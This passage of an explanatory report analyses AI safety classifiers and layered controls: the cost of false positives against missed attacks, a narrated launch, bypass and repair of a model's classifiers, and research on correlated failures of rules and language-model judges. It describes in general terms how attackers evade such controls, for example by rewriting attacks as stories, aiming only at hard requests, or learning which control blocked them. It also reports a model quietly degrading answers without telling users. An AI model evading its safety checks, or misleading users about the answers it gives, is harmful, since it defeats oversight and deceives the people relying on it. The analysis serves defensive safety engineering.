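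A developer can reduce these losses by lowering the first threshold. In the one-cent example, Anthropic's second stage would cost about $1,500 per million requests if it read everything, so each extra percentage point of escalation costs about $15. That is very little if it prevents one serious attack, although more escalation also leads to more users being wrongly blocked.

The company can find out what the first stage misses by sending a random sample of unescalated requests to the expensive check. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the first stage misses 5% of those. About one in 20,000 unescalated requests is then harmful, so a sample has to contain 200,000 requests to include about ten harmful ones. The computing would cost about $300, but if the expensive check also flags 0.1% of harmless requests, the company's staff would have to pick out those ten from about 200 false alarms.

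## Wrongly blocked users and the cost of repairs

When harmful requests are rare, most of the users blocked by even an accurate control are legitimate. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and refuses 0.05% of the total, the rate Anthropic measured for its cascade with a probe. If the 5,000 refusals include all 100 harmful requests, the other 4,900, or 98%, affect legitimate users. The share is higher if the cascade misses any harmful requests.

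Even if a better control cut wrongful refusals from 4,900 to 490 without missing any attacks, 83% of its refusals would still block legitimate users.

Some users are also wrongly blocked far more often than the average suggests. If the 4,900 mistakes were spread evenly across all requests, a person who sends 100 requests a month would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful refusal each month. But a control against biological and chemical weapons makes most of its mistakes on biologists and chemists. If they send 2% of the requests and account for all of the mistakes, the control wrongly blocks about 2.5% of their requests. A biologist who sends 100 requests a month then has a 92% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

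### Putting a price on each kind of error

When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of Google's probes, they weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Because the weights apply to rates, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false positive. If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, one percentage point of misses is one attack, while one percentage point of false positives is about 100,000 blocked requests. At that base rate, one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 wrongly blocked requests.

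In symbols, if w_m is the weight on the miss rate, w_f the weight on the false-positive rate and π the base rate, the implied price of a miss, measured in false positives, is

λ = (w_m / w_f) · (1 − π) / π

If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same weights would make one missed attack count as much as only about 100 false positives. A company that copies another company's weights without knowing its own base rate therefore can't tell how many false positives it is treating as equal to one missed attack.

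Kramár and colleagues first tried a ratio of 50 to 1 but abandoned it because the probes missed too many attacks. The table shows how the change affected the probe they eventually selected.

| | 50 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in long inputs missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
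| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

For the service with 10 million requests, the second setting would catch about 8 more of 100 short attacks and flag about 49,000 more ordinary requests. That is roughly 6,000 extra flags per extra attack caught, so the change is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than 6,000 times as much as a wrongly flagged request. Flags that only trigger a second check would cost much less.

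### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same day, it released Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks and run critical infrastructure. Fable 5 had external classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered it instead, and the user received a notice of the switch.

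According to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. This figure isn't directly comparable to the cascade's refusal rate of 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 50 requests and the flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of requests. Fable 5's classifiers also covered more subjects than the cascade did.

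The biology classifier was especially broad. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose to block almost all biology requests at launch because developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Every user would have had to use an older model during that delay, whereas the broad classifier sent only flagged requests to one. Biologists were therefore little worse off than they would have been without the release, and everyone else gained. The main drawback of releasing early was the risk that an attacker would get past the classifiers.

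Fable 5 also had invisible safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reports that the model gave degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes an apology in which Anthropic called its use of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff." The company had chosen them because it could target them narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected they would have to be broader and would flag more harmless requests.

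Visibility therefore raises the number of false positives but reduces the harm from each. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, complain or switch to another product, while a user who gets a quietly weakened answer may rely on it. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, describes a backlash against Fable 5's downgrades. The firm considers the visible switch more transparent but doubts that the change will satisfy everyone.

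### The suspension and the first repair

Three days after the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it issued an export control directive. The directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and says AI companies now need to consider whether to check their users' nationality.

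Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. If usage were constant, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would take 380 days to move as many sessions to other models as the suspension did. An identity check could have kept the model available to many users, though most would have found it a nuisance.

The bypass may not have helped any attacker. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic has the most to gain from that finding, though it also reports that testers at the US Department of Commerce considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Whatever the true danger, the episode shows that the harm h in the cost formula has to include how a government might react to a miss, as well as how an attacker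 might use it.

Anthropic repaired the flaw by training a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques nobody has reported yet. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another newsletter article, describes the model's return to the market after about three weeks.

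Because the classifier is separate from the main model, Anthropic could repair it without retraining Fable 5 or retesting its general abilities. The new false positives did not affect users of Mythos 5, which has the same weights. If Anthropic could have changed its safeguards only when releasing a new model, the repair would have waited for Fable 5.1, which came out 84 days after Fable 5.

### What the safety margin blocks

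After the return, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Designed to block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, turning a flaw into a working attack | Designed to block, because the classifiers can't verify who is asking |
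| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allowed many requests but blocked a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs | Designed to allow, but blocked some |

The safety margin of probably harmless requests covers much of the third category and part of the fourth, and more training can reduce the mistakes there. Blocks in the second category are harder to avoid because the classifier would need proof of who is asking. For example, it might block someone a company has hired to break into its own network.

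The owner of the login page, who asked the coding assistant to find the security holes and test them, would have run into both problems. Finding common holes is low-risk dual use, so Fable 5 might have allowed it. Testing them by trying to break in is high-risk, so the classifier would have tried to block it.

### Repairs in August and September

Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on August 7, 59 days after the launch. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to allow specific harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Users could then ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

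Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85% more narrowly, as the drop in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. A student would therefore have noticed a large improvement, while a scientist developing a drug might have noticed almost none. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no miss rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a decision to block less.

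The cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1, released on September 1, interrupted users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about 60% less often per session. Anthropic first presents this as a reduction in false positives, then explains that part of the drop came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws, which the earlier safeguards often blocked. It still sends an Opus model requests to break into systems, write attack code, or find flaws in compiled programs, whose source code the user may not have. The login page's owner would now get Fable's help with only the first half of the request.

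Some evidence suggests that the classifier did not become lax. The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifier flagged essentially all of the harmful examples in an internal test. However, the examples were fixed, so the test did not measure how well the classifier catches attackers who adjust their inputs.

The same document explains why better classifiers alone will not eliminate the mistakes. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and its safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5. In the cost formula, a more capable model raises h, the harm from a miss, and a higher h justifies blocking more legitimate requests. As models become more capable, the classifier therefore has to improve just to keep the number of false positives steady.

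In November, Anthropic again used one underlying model for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with the stronger safeguards only on Fable (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). The price fell by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

### Why a fallback costs less than a refusal

A user whose request is refused loses the whole value of the answer, while one whose request falls back to another model loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers. At launch, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!* If prices are a rough guide to value, users lose half as much from a fallback as from a refusal. A developer could then accept twice as many false positives for the same loss to its users, which makes a wide safety margin easier to justify.

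Test results give another estimate. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Anthropic reports a score of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two models have the same weights, so the 5.1-percentage-point gap comes from the safeguards, apart from any chance variation. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic gave a zero to every task in which Fable's safeguards intervened. Users whose software cannot switch models face the same result, because a block ends their task.

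A fallback is safe only if the weaker model can answer the flagged request without doing serious harm. Here the fallback adds little risk, because an attacker could have used Opus 4.8 directly. The *System Card* concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help with cybersecurity tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This argument applies only to requests that the classifiers catch. It also depends on Opus 4.8's own safeguards, because requests that no model should answer still need a refusal.

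Large developers can offer a fallback cheaply because they already run several models. The maker of the coding assistant would have to rent a second model, write the software that switches to it, and test whether it handles flagged requests properly. If only a few users see a block, a clear refusal with a way to complain may be the better investment.

### Verified access for professionals

Some blocks depend on who is asking, and a developer can reduce them by verifying a user's identity once instead of judging each request without knowing it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for defensive security work. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, set up with the US government, gives approved scientists a version of Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, while Anthropic's other safeguards stay in place. At release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US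 organizations. Anthropic has since expanded both programs, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Checking identity outside the conversation is also more reliable than letting users vouch for themselves, because an intruder can type "I own this page" as easily as the owner can. The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

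Vetting is a fixed cost, so it suits heavy users. Suppose it costs $1,500 to vet a customer, counting both sides' time, and each wrongly flagged request costs $1. A security firm with 600 such requests a month would recover the cost in two and a half months. An independent researcher with six a month would need more than 20 years. Vetting therefore helps established organizations most, while freelancers, students and many people outside the United States still have their requests wrongly flagged.

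Microsoft similarly requires businesses to get its approval before turning off the standard content filters on its cloud. Anthropic gives approved customers a model whose safeguards it has relaxed for a particular kind of work, while Microsoft gives approved businesses control over a setting. Microsoft's arrangement is more flexible, but the customer has to design its own replacement checks. In both cases, anyone who steals an approved customer's password also gets the relaxed safeguards, so the provider still needs to watch for misuse.

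### Deciding how quickly to repair a flaw

A developer that learns of a bypass can often release a crude repair quickly or a more precise one later. The crude repair blocks the bypass but adds false positives until the precise one is ready. It is worth releasing first if

L > n · Δf · b

where L is the expected loss per day while the bypass works, n is the number of legitimate requests per day, Δf is the extra share of them that the crude repair flags, and b is the cost of each false positive. If a service receives a million requests a day and the crude repair flags an extra 0.1%, it wrongly flags about 1,000 more each day. At $1 per refusal, the repair is worthwhile if the bypass would otherwise cost more than $1,000 a day. If a fallback lowers the cost of each flag to 50 cents, the figure is $500.

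During the suspension, L included everything Anthropic lost by keeping Fable 5 off the market, so even a repair with many false positives made sense. The extra flags on coding requests lasted for up to two months, until Fable 5.1 was released with more precise safeguards. The same logic applied to launching with almost all of biology blocked.

L is usually hard to estimate, and treating every bypass as an emergency would waste staff time and burden users with hasty repairs. Anthropic has drafted a scale with industry partners that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools is rated 0.

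Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This way of scoring directs repairs to where they prevent the most harm. But the comparison with existing tools includes other companies' models, so a jailbreak is rated less serious whenever a rival releases a stronger or less protected model. If every developer applied the scale this way, each could cite the others' models as a reason not to hurry repairs. The draft partly guards against lenient ratings by allowing reviewers to raise a rating above the calculated level but not to lower it.

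Finding false positives takes work too, because a wrongly blocked user may simply leave, whereas an attacker who gets past a control may reveal the flaw by causing damage. Anthropic lets users report and appeal mistaken flags, and it also uses the conversations it stores for 30 days to find false positives. A small company could start with a button that says "This was a mistake" and have someone read a sample of the blocked requests each week. In the opening example, at least 98% of refusals hit legitimate users, so a sample of 100 would contain about 98 mistakes.

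## Why several controls can fail together

A company whose safety control misses 10% of harmful requests might add another that also misses 10% and expect only 1% to get past both. The true figure could be anywhere from 0%, if the controls never miss the same request, to 10%, if they always miss the same ones.

### The argument for defense in depth

The term "defense in depth" comes from World War I, when armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line still faced more lines behind it. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the agency's use of the term to the Manhattan Project. The NRC (2016) quotes a 1957 report by its predecessor, which argued that even the destruction of a reactor's core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached."

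*Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017) says the International Atomic Energy Agency first described five levels of nuclear defense in 1988. NEI Magazine, a trade publication, lists them as preventing abnormal operation, detecting and controlling it, protecting the core, limiting the consequences of an accident, and limiting the harm from radiation. Each level does something different, whereas an AI system's input checks, guard models and output checks mostly rely on recognizing harm, so a well-disguised attack can defeat all of them. Limiting what an agent's tools can reach is closer to the later nuclear levels, because it reduces the damage even if no check recognizes the attack.

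AI developers such as Anthropic have adopted the idea, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that security guidance for language models routinely recommends layers, sometimes on the explicit grounds that different defenses probably make uncorrelated mistakes. The full argument has four steps:

1. Every control misses some harmful requests.
2. A harmful request succeeds only if every control misses it.
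3. Whether one control misses a request has no bearing on whether another does.
4. The share of harmful requests that succeed is therefore the product of the miss rates.

Few people dispute that every control misses something. A request must get past every control when any one of them can block it, but not in a cascade, where the expensive check never receives what the cheap one lets through. The assumption that controls fail independently is much harder to defend. The NRC's definition of defense in depth, quoted in *Risk Informed and Performance Based Evaluation of Defense-in-depth* (Wallace, Fleming and Afzali, 2018), calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense," which makes independence something designers have to achieve.

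### The joint miss rate of two controls

Suppose one control misses 10% of all harmful requests, and a second also misses 10% overall but 40% of those the first one missed. Together they miss 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give 1%, but that calculation is correct only if each control does as well on the other's misses as it does on other harmful requests.

The exact formula for two controls that judge the same requests is

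joint miss rate = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ (rho) is the failure correlation. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if the controls tend to miss the same requests, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. In the example with a 4% joint miss rate, it is 0.33.

| Failure correlation | Joint miss rate if each control misses 10% | Joint miss rate if each control misses 1% |
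|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate of the weaker pair and makes that of the stronger pair eleven times as high. Multiplying the individual miss rates is therefore most misleading when the controls are good.

A weaker control can also miss everything a stronger one misses even when the correlation between their misses is only moderate. If one control misses 1% of harmful requests and another misses 10%, that correlation cannot exceed about 0.30. At that maximum, the weaker control catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

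A company can avoid assuming independence by measuring the joint miss rate directly, but this takes many tests. To be 99% confident that no more than one attack in 1,000 gets past all its controls, it must try about 4,600 attacks and see none succeed. For one in 10,000, it would need 46,000. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give these figures for safety systems in general and report that engineers completed such a test for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. For life-critical software, the required failure rates are too low to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

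### How unequal difficulty creates correlation

Two controls can miss the same requests even if their developers never communicate or share code or data. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, using programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and the hard ones tend to make every team's program fail.

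The same reasoning applies to safety controls. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognize, and each control misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each control misses 91% of those. Within each group, the controls miss requests independently of each other.

- One control misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 10% of all harmful requests.
- Two controls both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3%.

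In this example, each control misses 10% of requests, and about 8.3% get past both. Multiplying the two miss rates would give only 1%. The joint rate is higher because 91% of the requests that get past one control are hard, and the other control usually misses those too. The correlation between their failures is 0.81, although neither control affects the other.

In general, if θ is the chance that a control misses a particular request, the joint miss rate of two controls developed in the same way is the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.073. The variance is zero only if every request is equally hard, so Eckhardt and Lee concluded that independent failures are unlikely in most applications.

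Google's tests of its cybersecurity controls suggest that some attacks are harder to detect than others. Its selected probe and its Gemini judge both missed far more of the attacks rewritten as stories than of those hidden in long inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how unequal difficulty could affect five programs that decide by majority vote. If the programs failed independently, the group would fail over 100,000 times less often than a single program, but in their model it failed about 100 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs in their model instead of five. They had no data on difficulty, so these figures depend on a distribution they chose as plausible.

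### An experiment with 27 programs

N-version programming means running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

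The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

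Several students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Programs from both universities shared failures, so similar teaching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked which parts were hardest, the students gave similar answers.

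The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. They did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out that groups of three programs from this experiment were, on average, ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain does not guarantee that a particular group will do well.

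Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that the question has become practical again because language models make extra versions of a program easy to write.

### Choosing controls with different weaknesses

Controls can fail together less often if their developers deliberately use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Because each method has its own pattern of difficulty, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same requests are hard for both methods. The covariance can be negative, in which case the two controls fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

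Suppose half of all attacks are in plain words and half are disguised. One control misses 1% of the plain attacks and 19% of the disguised ones, and another does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.19%. Two controls that both had the first one's miss rates would together miss about 1.8%.

Littlewood and colleagues caution against assuming a negative covariance in a real application. But methods do not need opposite weaknesses to be useful together. If the individual miss rates stay the same, two methods with partly different weaknesses should still, on average, catch more than the same method used twice.

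A company should therefore choose its controls as a set. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, make this point about programs that detect intruders on a network. The two detectors with the best individual scores are not necessarily the best pair. The following invented figures show how this can happen, again with equal numbers of plain and disguised attacks:

| Control | Plain attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | All attacks missed |
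|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| B | 4% | 30% | 17% |
| C | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

If misses are independent within each type of attack, A and B together miss 4.5% of all attacks, while A and C miss only 1.2%. C has the worst overall score but is the best partner for A. A buyer who saw only the overall scores would probably have chosen B, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack. A control that is weak enough will still be a poor partner, however unusual its weaknesses.

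### Shared causes and the beta factor

Controls can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. If several checks run on one server, a crash can stop them all. Anthropic's first input and output classifiers learned from the same constitution, so a harm missing from it could have got past both.

Reliability engineers describe common-cause failures with the beta factor, β. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines it as the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause makes the others fail too. For safety controls, β is the share of one control's misses whose cause also makes every other control miss.

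Suppose each control misses 10% of harmful requests and β is 10%. Then 1% of harmful requests get past every control for a shared reason, and each control misses about another 9% for reasons of its own. Two controls together miss about 1% + 0.09², or 1.8%, and three miss about 1.1%. Adding more controls can't bring the joint miss rate below 1%, so the company would do better to find and remove the shared cause. In the example of the constitution, it could ask outside experts to look for missing harms.

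The beta factor is simple because it summarizes every shared cause in one number. It is less suitable when a hard request defeats most controls but not all, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

### How false positives add up

A harmful request succeeds only if every control misses it, but a legitimate request fails if any one of them blocks it. With two controls, the combined false-positive rate is

f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂

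where f₁ and f₂ are the separate false-positive rates and f₁₂ is the share of legitimate requests that both controls block. Overlap is therefore useful here. Two controls that wrongly block the same 1% of requests still block only 1%, while two that never block the same ones block 2%.

The table shows the effect of adding controls that each miss 10% of harmful requests and block 1% of legitimate ones. The column for unequal difficulty uses the earlier mix of 90% easy and 10% hard requests, and the last column assumes that false positives are independent.

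| Number of controls | Harmful requests missed if misses are independent | Harmful requests missed with unequal difficulty | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 6.2% | 4.9% |

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Adding a second control blocks about 9,900 more legitimate requests. If the two controls' misses are independent, the second also stops 90 more harmful requests, or one for every 110 extra false positives. If some harmful requests are harder to catch than others, it stops only 17 more, or one for every 580.

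The company could raise both thresholds so that the pair still blocks only 1% of legitimate requests, but each control would then miss more attacks. Comparing the pair with a single control at its old threshold is unfair because, with a lower threshold, the single control could also block 2% of legitimate requests and might catch as many attacks as the pair.

### What a second control still adds

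Correlated failures reduce the gain from a second control, but they eliminate it only if the second control catches nothing that the first one missed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* calculates this gain as the first control's miss rate, p₁, times the share of those misses that the second control catches. With unequal difficulty, the gain is 10% × 17%, or 1.7 percentage points, compared with 9 points if the failures were independent.

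The value of the extra 1.7 points depends on the harm. If each wrongly blocked request costs $1, the extra control pays for itself when a miss costs more than about $580, before counting the cost of computing. The control is therefore easy to justify against biological weapons but doubtful as a filter for rude replies.

The company could also spend the money on improving the control it already has. OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that a limited budget forces a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. A commenter on the article objects that safety engineers don't see multiple barriers as an excuse for weak ones, because even a great barrier sometimes fails. Both points are reasonable, but in the example, improving the one control is more effective than adding four more. Halving its miss rate on hard requests would reduce its overall misses from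 10% to 5.4%, compared with 6.2% for five unimproved controls together.

A control usually gets harder to improve as it gets better, which is one reason OscarD gives for spreading money across layers. A company therefore needs to know how much the next improvement to its existing control would cost before it buys another.

### Accidents and attackers

Unlike accidents, attacks are aimed at weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the difference with the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. A fire at one site is very unlikely to coincide with fires at the other 12. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, breaking into all 13 takes 13 times as much work as breaking into one. But if all 13 run software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who has used it to break into one server can break into the rest with almost no extra effort.

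An attacker who discovers what makes a request hard can also send only hard requests. The joint miss rate of 8.3% holds only if 10% of harmful requests are hard. When every request is hard, one control misses 91% of them, two together miss 83%, and five together miss 62%.

Some security specialists object to using probabilities for deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini reply that even if the attacker knows what comes next, the defender does not, and probability is the way to reason about the defender's uncertainty. They accept that the pattern of attacks changes once someone finds a hole, because attackers may then use it intensively until the defender repairs it.

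Extra controls can still make an attacker's work harder, because a request that gets past one may fail at another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* notes that far fewer requests may get past all the controls at once than separate tests suggest. It also warns that separate tests can err in the other direction, so a company has to test the complete system against people who are trying to break it.

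How much a second control slows an attacker depends partly on what the attacker can learn from each failed try. Suppose each of two controls misses one try in 100, independently of the other. An attacker who learns only that a request failed needs about 10,000 tries on average to get past both. An attacker who can tell which control blocked a request, and can keep the wording that got past one while working on the other, needs about 200.

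A developer can make it harder for an attacker to tell which control blocked a request by showing the same refusal for every control, although a very fast refusal may still reveal that an input check blocked it. If the provider suspends each account after 20 blocked requests, the attacker who can't tell the controls apart would need about 500 accounts, compared with about 10 for the one who can.

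## Measured overlap between the failures of AI safety controls

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often real AI safety controls miss the same cases, and the results depend heavily on which controls they combine. In one test, a set of written rules and a language model missed the same dangerous actions about as often as multiplying their miss rates would predict. Two language models did so almost five times as often as predicted.

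### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang tested controls that decide whether an agent may carry out an action, such as running a command or changing a database. Of the 1,119 actions in the test, 560 were labeled as ones to block, 379 as ones to allow and 180 as ones to warn about. Yang calculated miss rates from the 560 dangerous actions.

One control was a layer of 174 pattern rules that search the text of the action. The other four were judges, language models that read the action and decide what should happen to it. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

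| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

About half of the dangerous actions that got past Opus also got past Haiku, so Haiku did much worse on them than on dangerous actions in general. The rules missed 12% of the actions that got past Opus, close to their usual miss rate, probably because they match exact strings of characters, while both judges respond to what the action seems to mean.

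Rules are also far cheaper to run than a second judge. However, the rules in Guard-Chain, the three-stage input check, caught almost nothing in one test. Rules probably do better on commands because many dangerous commands contain recognizable words, while a person can ask for harmful help in many different ways. For the maker of the coding assistant, rules are therefore more promising as a check on the assistant's commands than on its users' requests.

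### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang describes each group of controls by its number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent controls, each with the group's average miss rate, that would miss as much as the group did. If g is that average and n independent controls each miss a share g, together they miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate P and solving for n gives

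n = ln P / ln g

The average is the geometric mean, which for two controls is the square root of the product of their miss rates. Haiku and Opus both have a miss rate of 0.105, so g is also 0.105, and P is 0.052. The result is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3, which means the two judges gave as much protection as about 1.3 independent ones.

If two controls have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same actions, n is 1. If their miss rates differ, the minimum n is higher. By one way of counting, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of dangerous actions. Pairing it with Haiku would give an n of 1.31 even if Haiku missed every action that GPT-5.5 missed, so the pair's measured n of 1.40 is close to total overlap.

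A judge could also refer an action to a person for review, so the miss rate depends on whether a referral counts as a miss. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than the other judges did. Counting those referrals as misses raises its miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%. The table shows both ways of counting.

| Controls | Dangerous actions missed by all, if referrals count as caught | Equivalent layers | Dangerous actions missed by all, if referrals count as missed | Equivalent layers |
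|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 1.40 | 31 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

When referrals count as misses, the rules combined with either Haiku or Opus missed fewer dangerous actions than the four judges together, with roughly a quarter as many judge calls. When referrals count as catches, the four judges missed the fewest, mostly because GPT-5.5 referred so many actions. A company should count referrals as catches only if someone reviews them before the action goes ahead.

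### Why a better score can add nothing

A company choosing another control might compare the candidates' separate miss rates. Yang tested whether this works by adding a fourth control to each possible group of three judges from a set of four. These four groups of judges missed 98 dangerous actions in total, counting an action once for each group that missed it and counting referrals as misses.

| Added control | Its miss rate when used alone | Extra actions caught, out of 98 |
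|---|---|---|
| The rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The rules with additions for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| The fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The additional cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught no dangerous actions that the judges had missed. Nearly all the newly detected actions were in a set about cloud services and similar systems, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

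The fourth judge and the original rules had nearly the same miss rate, but the rules caught about four times as many of the remaining actions. Like the original rules, the simple list used a different method from the judges, but it was too weak to add much. A buyer should therefore collect the dangerous actions that its current controls miss and test each candidate control on them.

### How far the result applies

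In Yang's test, nobody was trying to get past the controls. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, and may also find wording that misleads a judge. The low joint miss rate of the rules and Opus is therefore weak evidence of how well the pair would withstand such an attacker.

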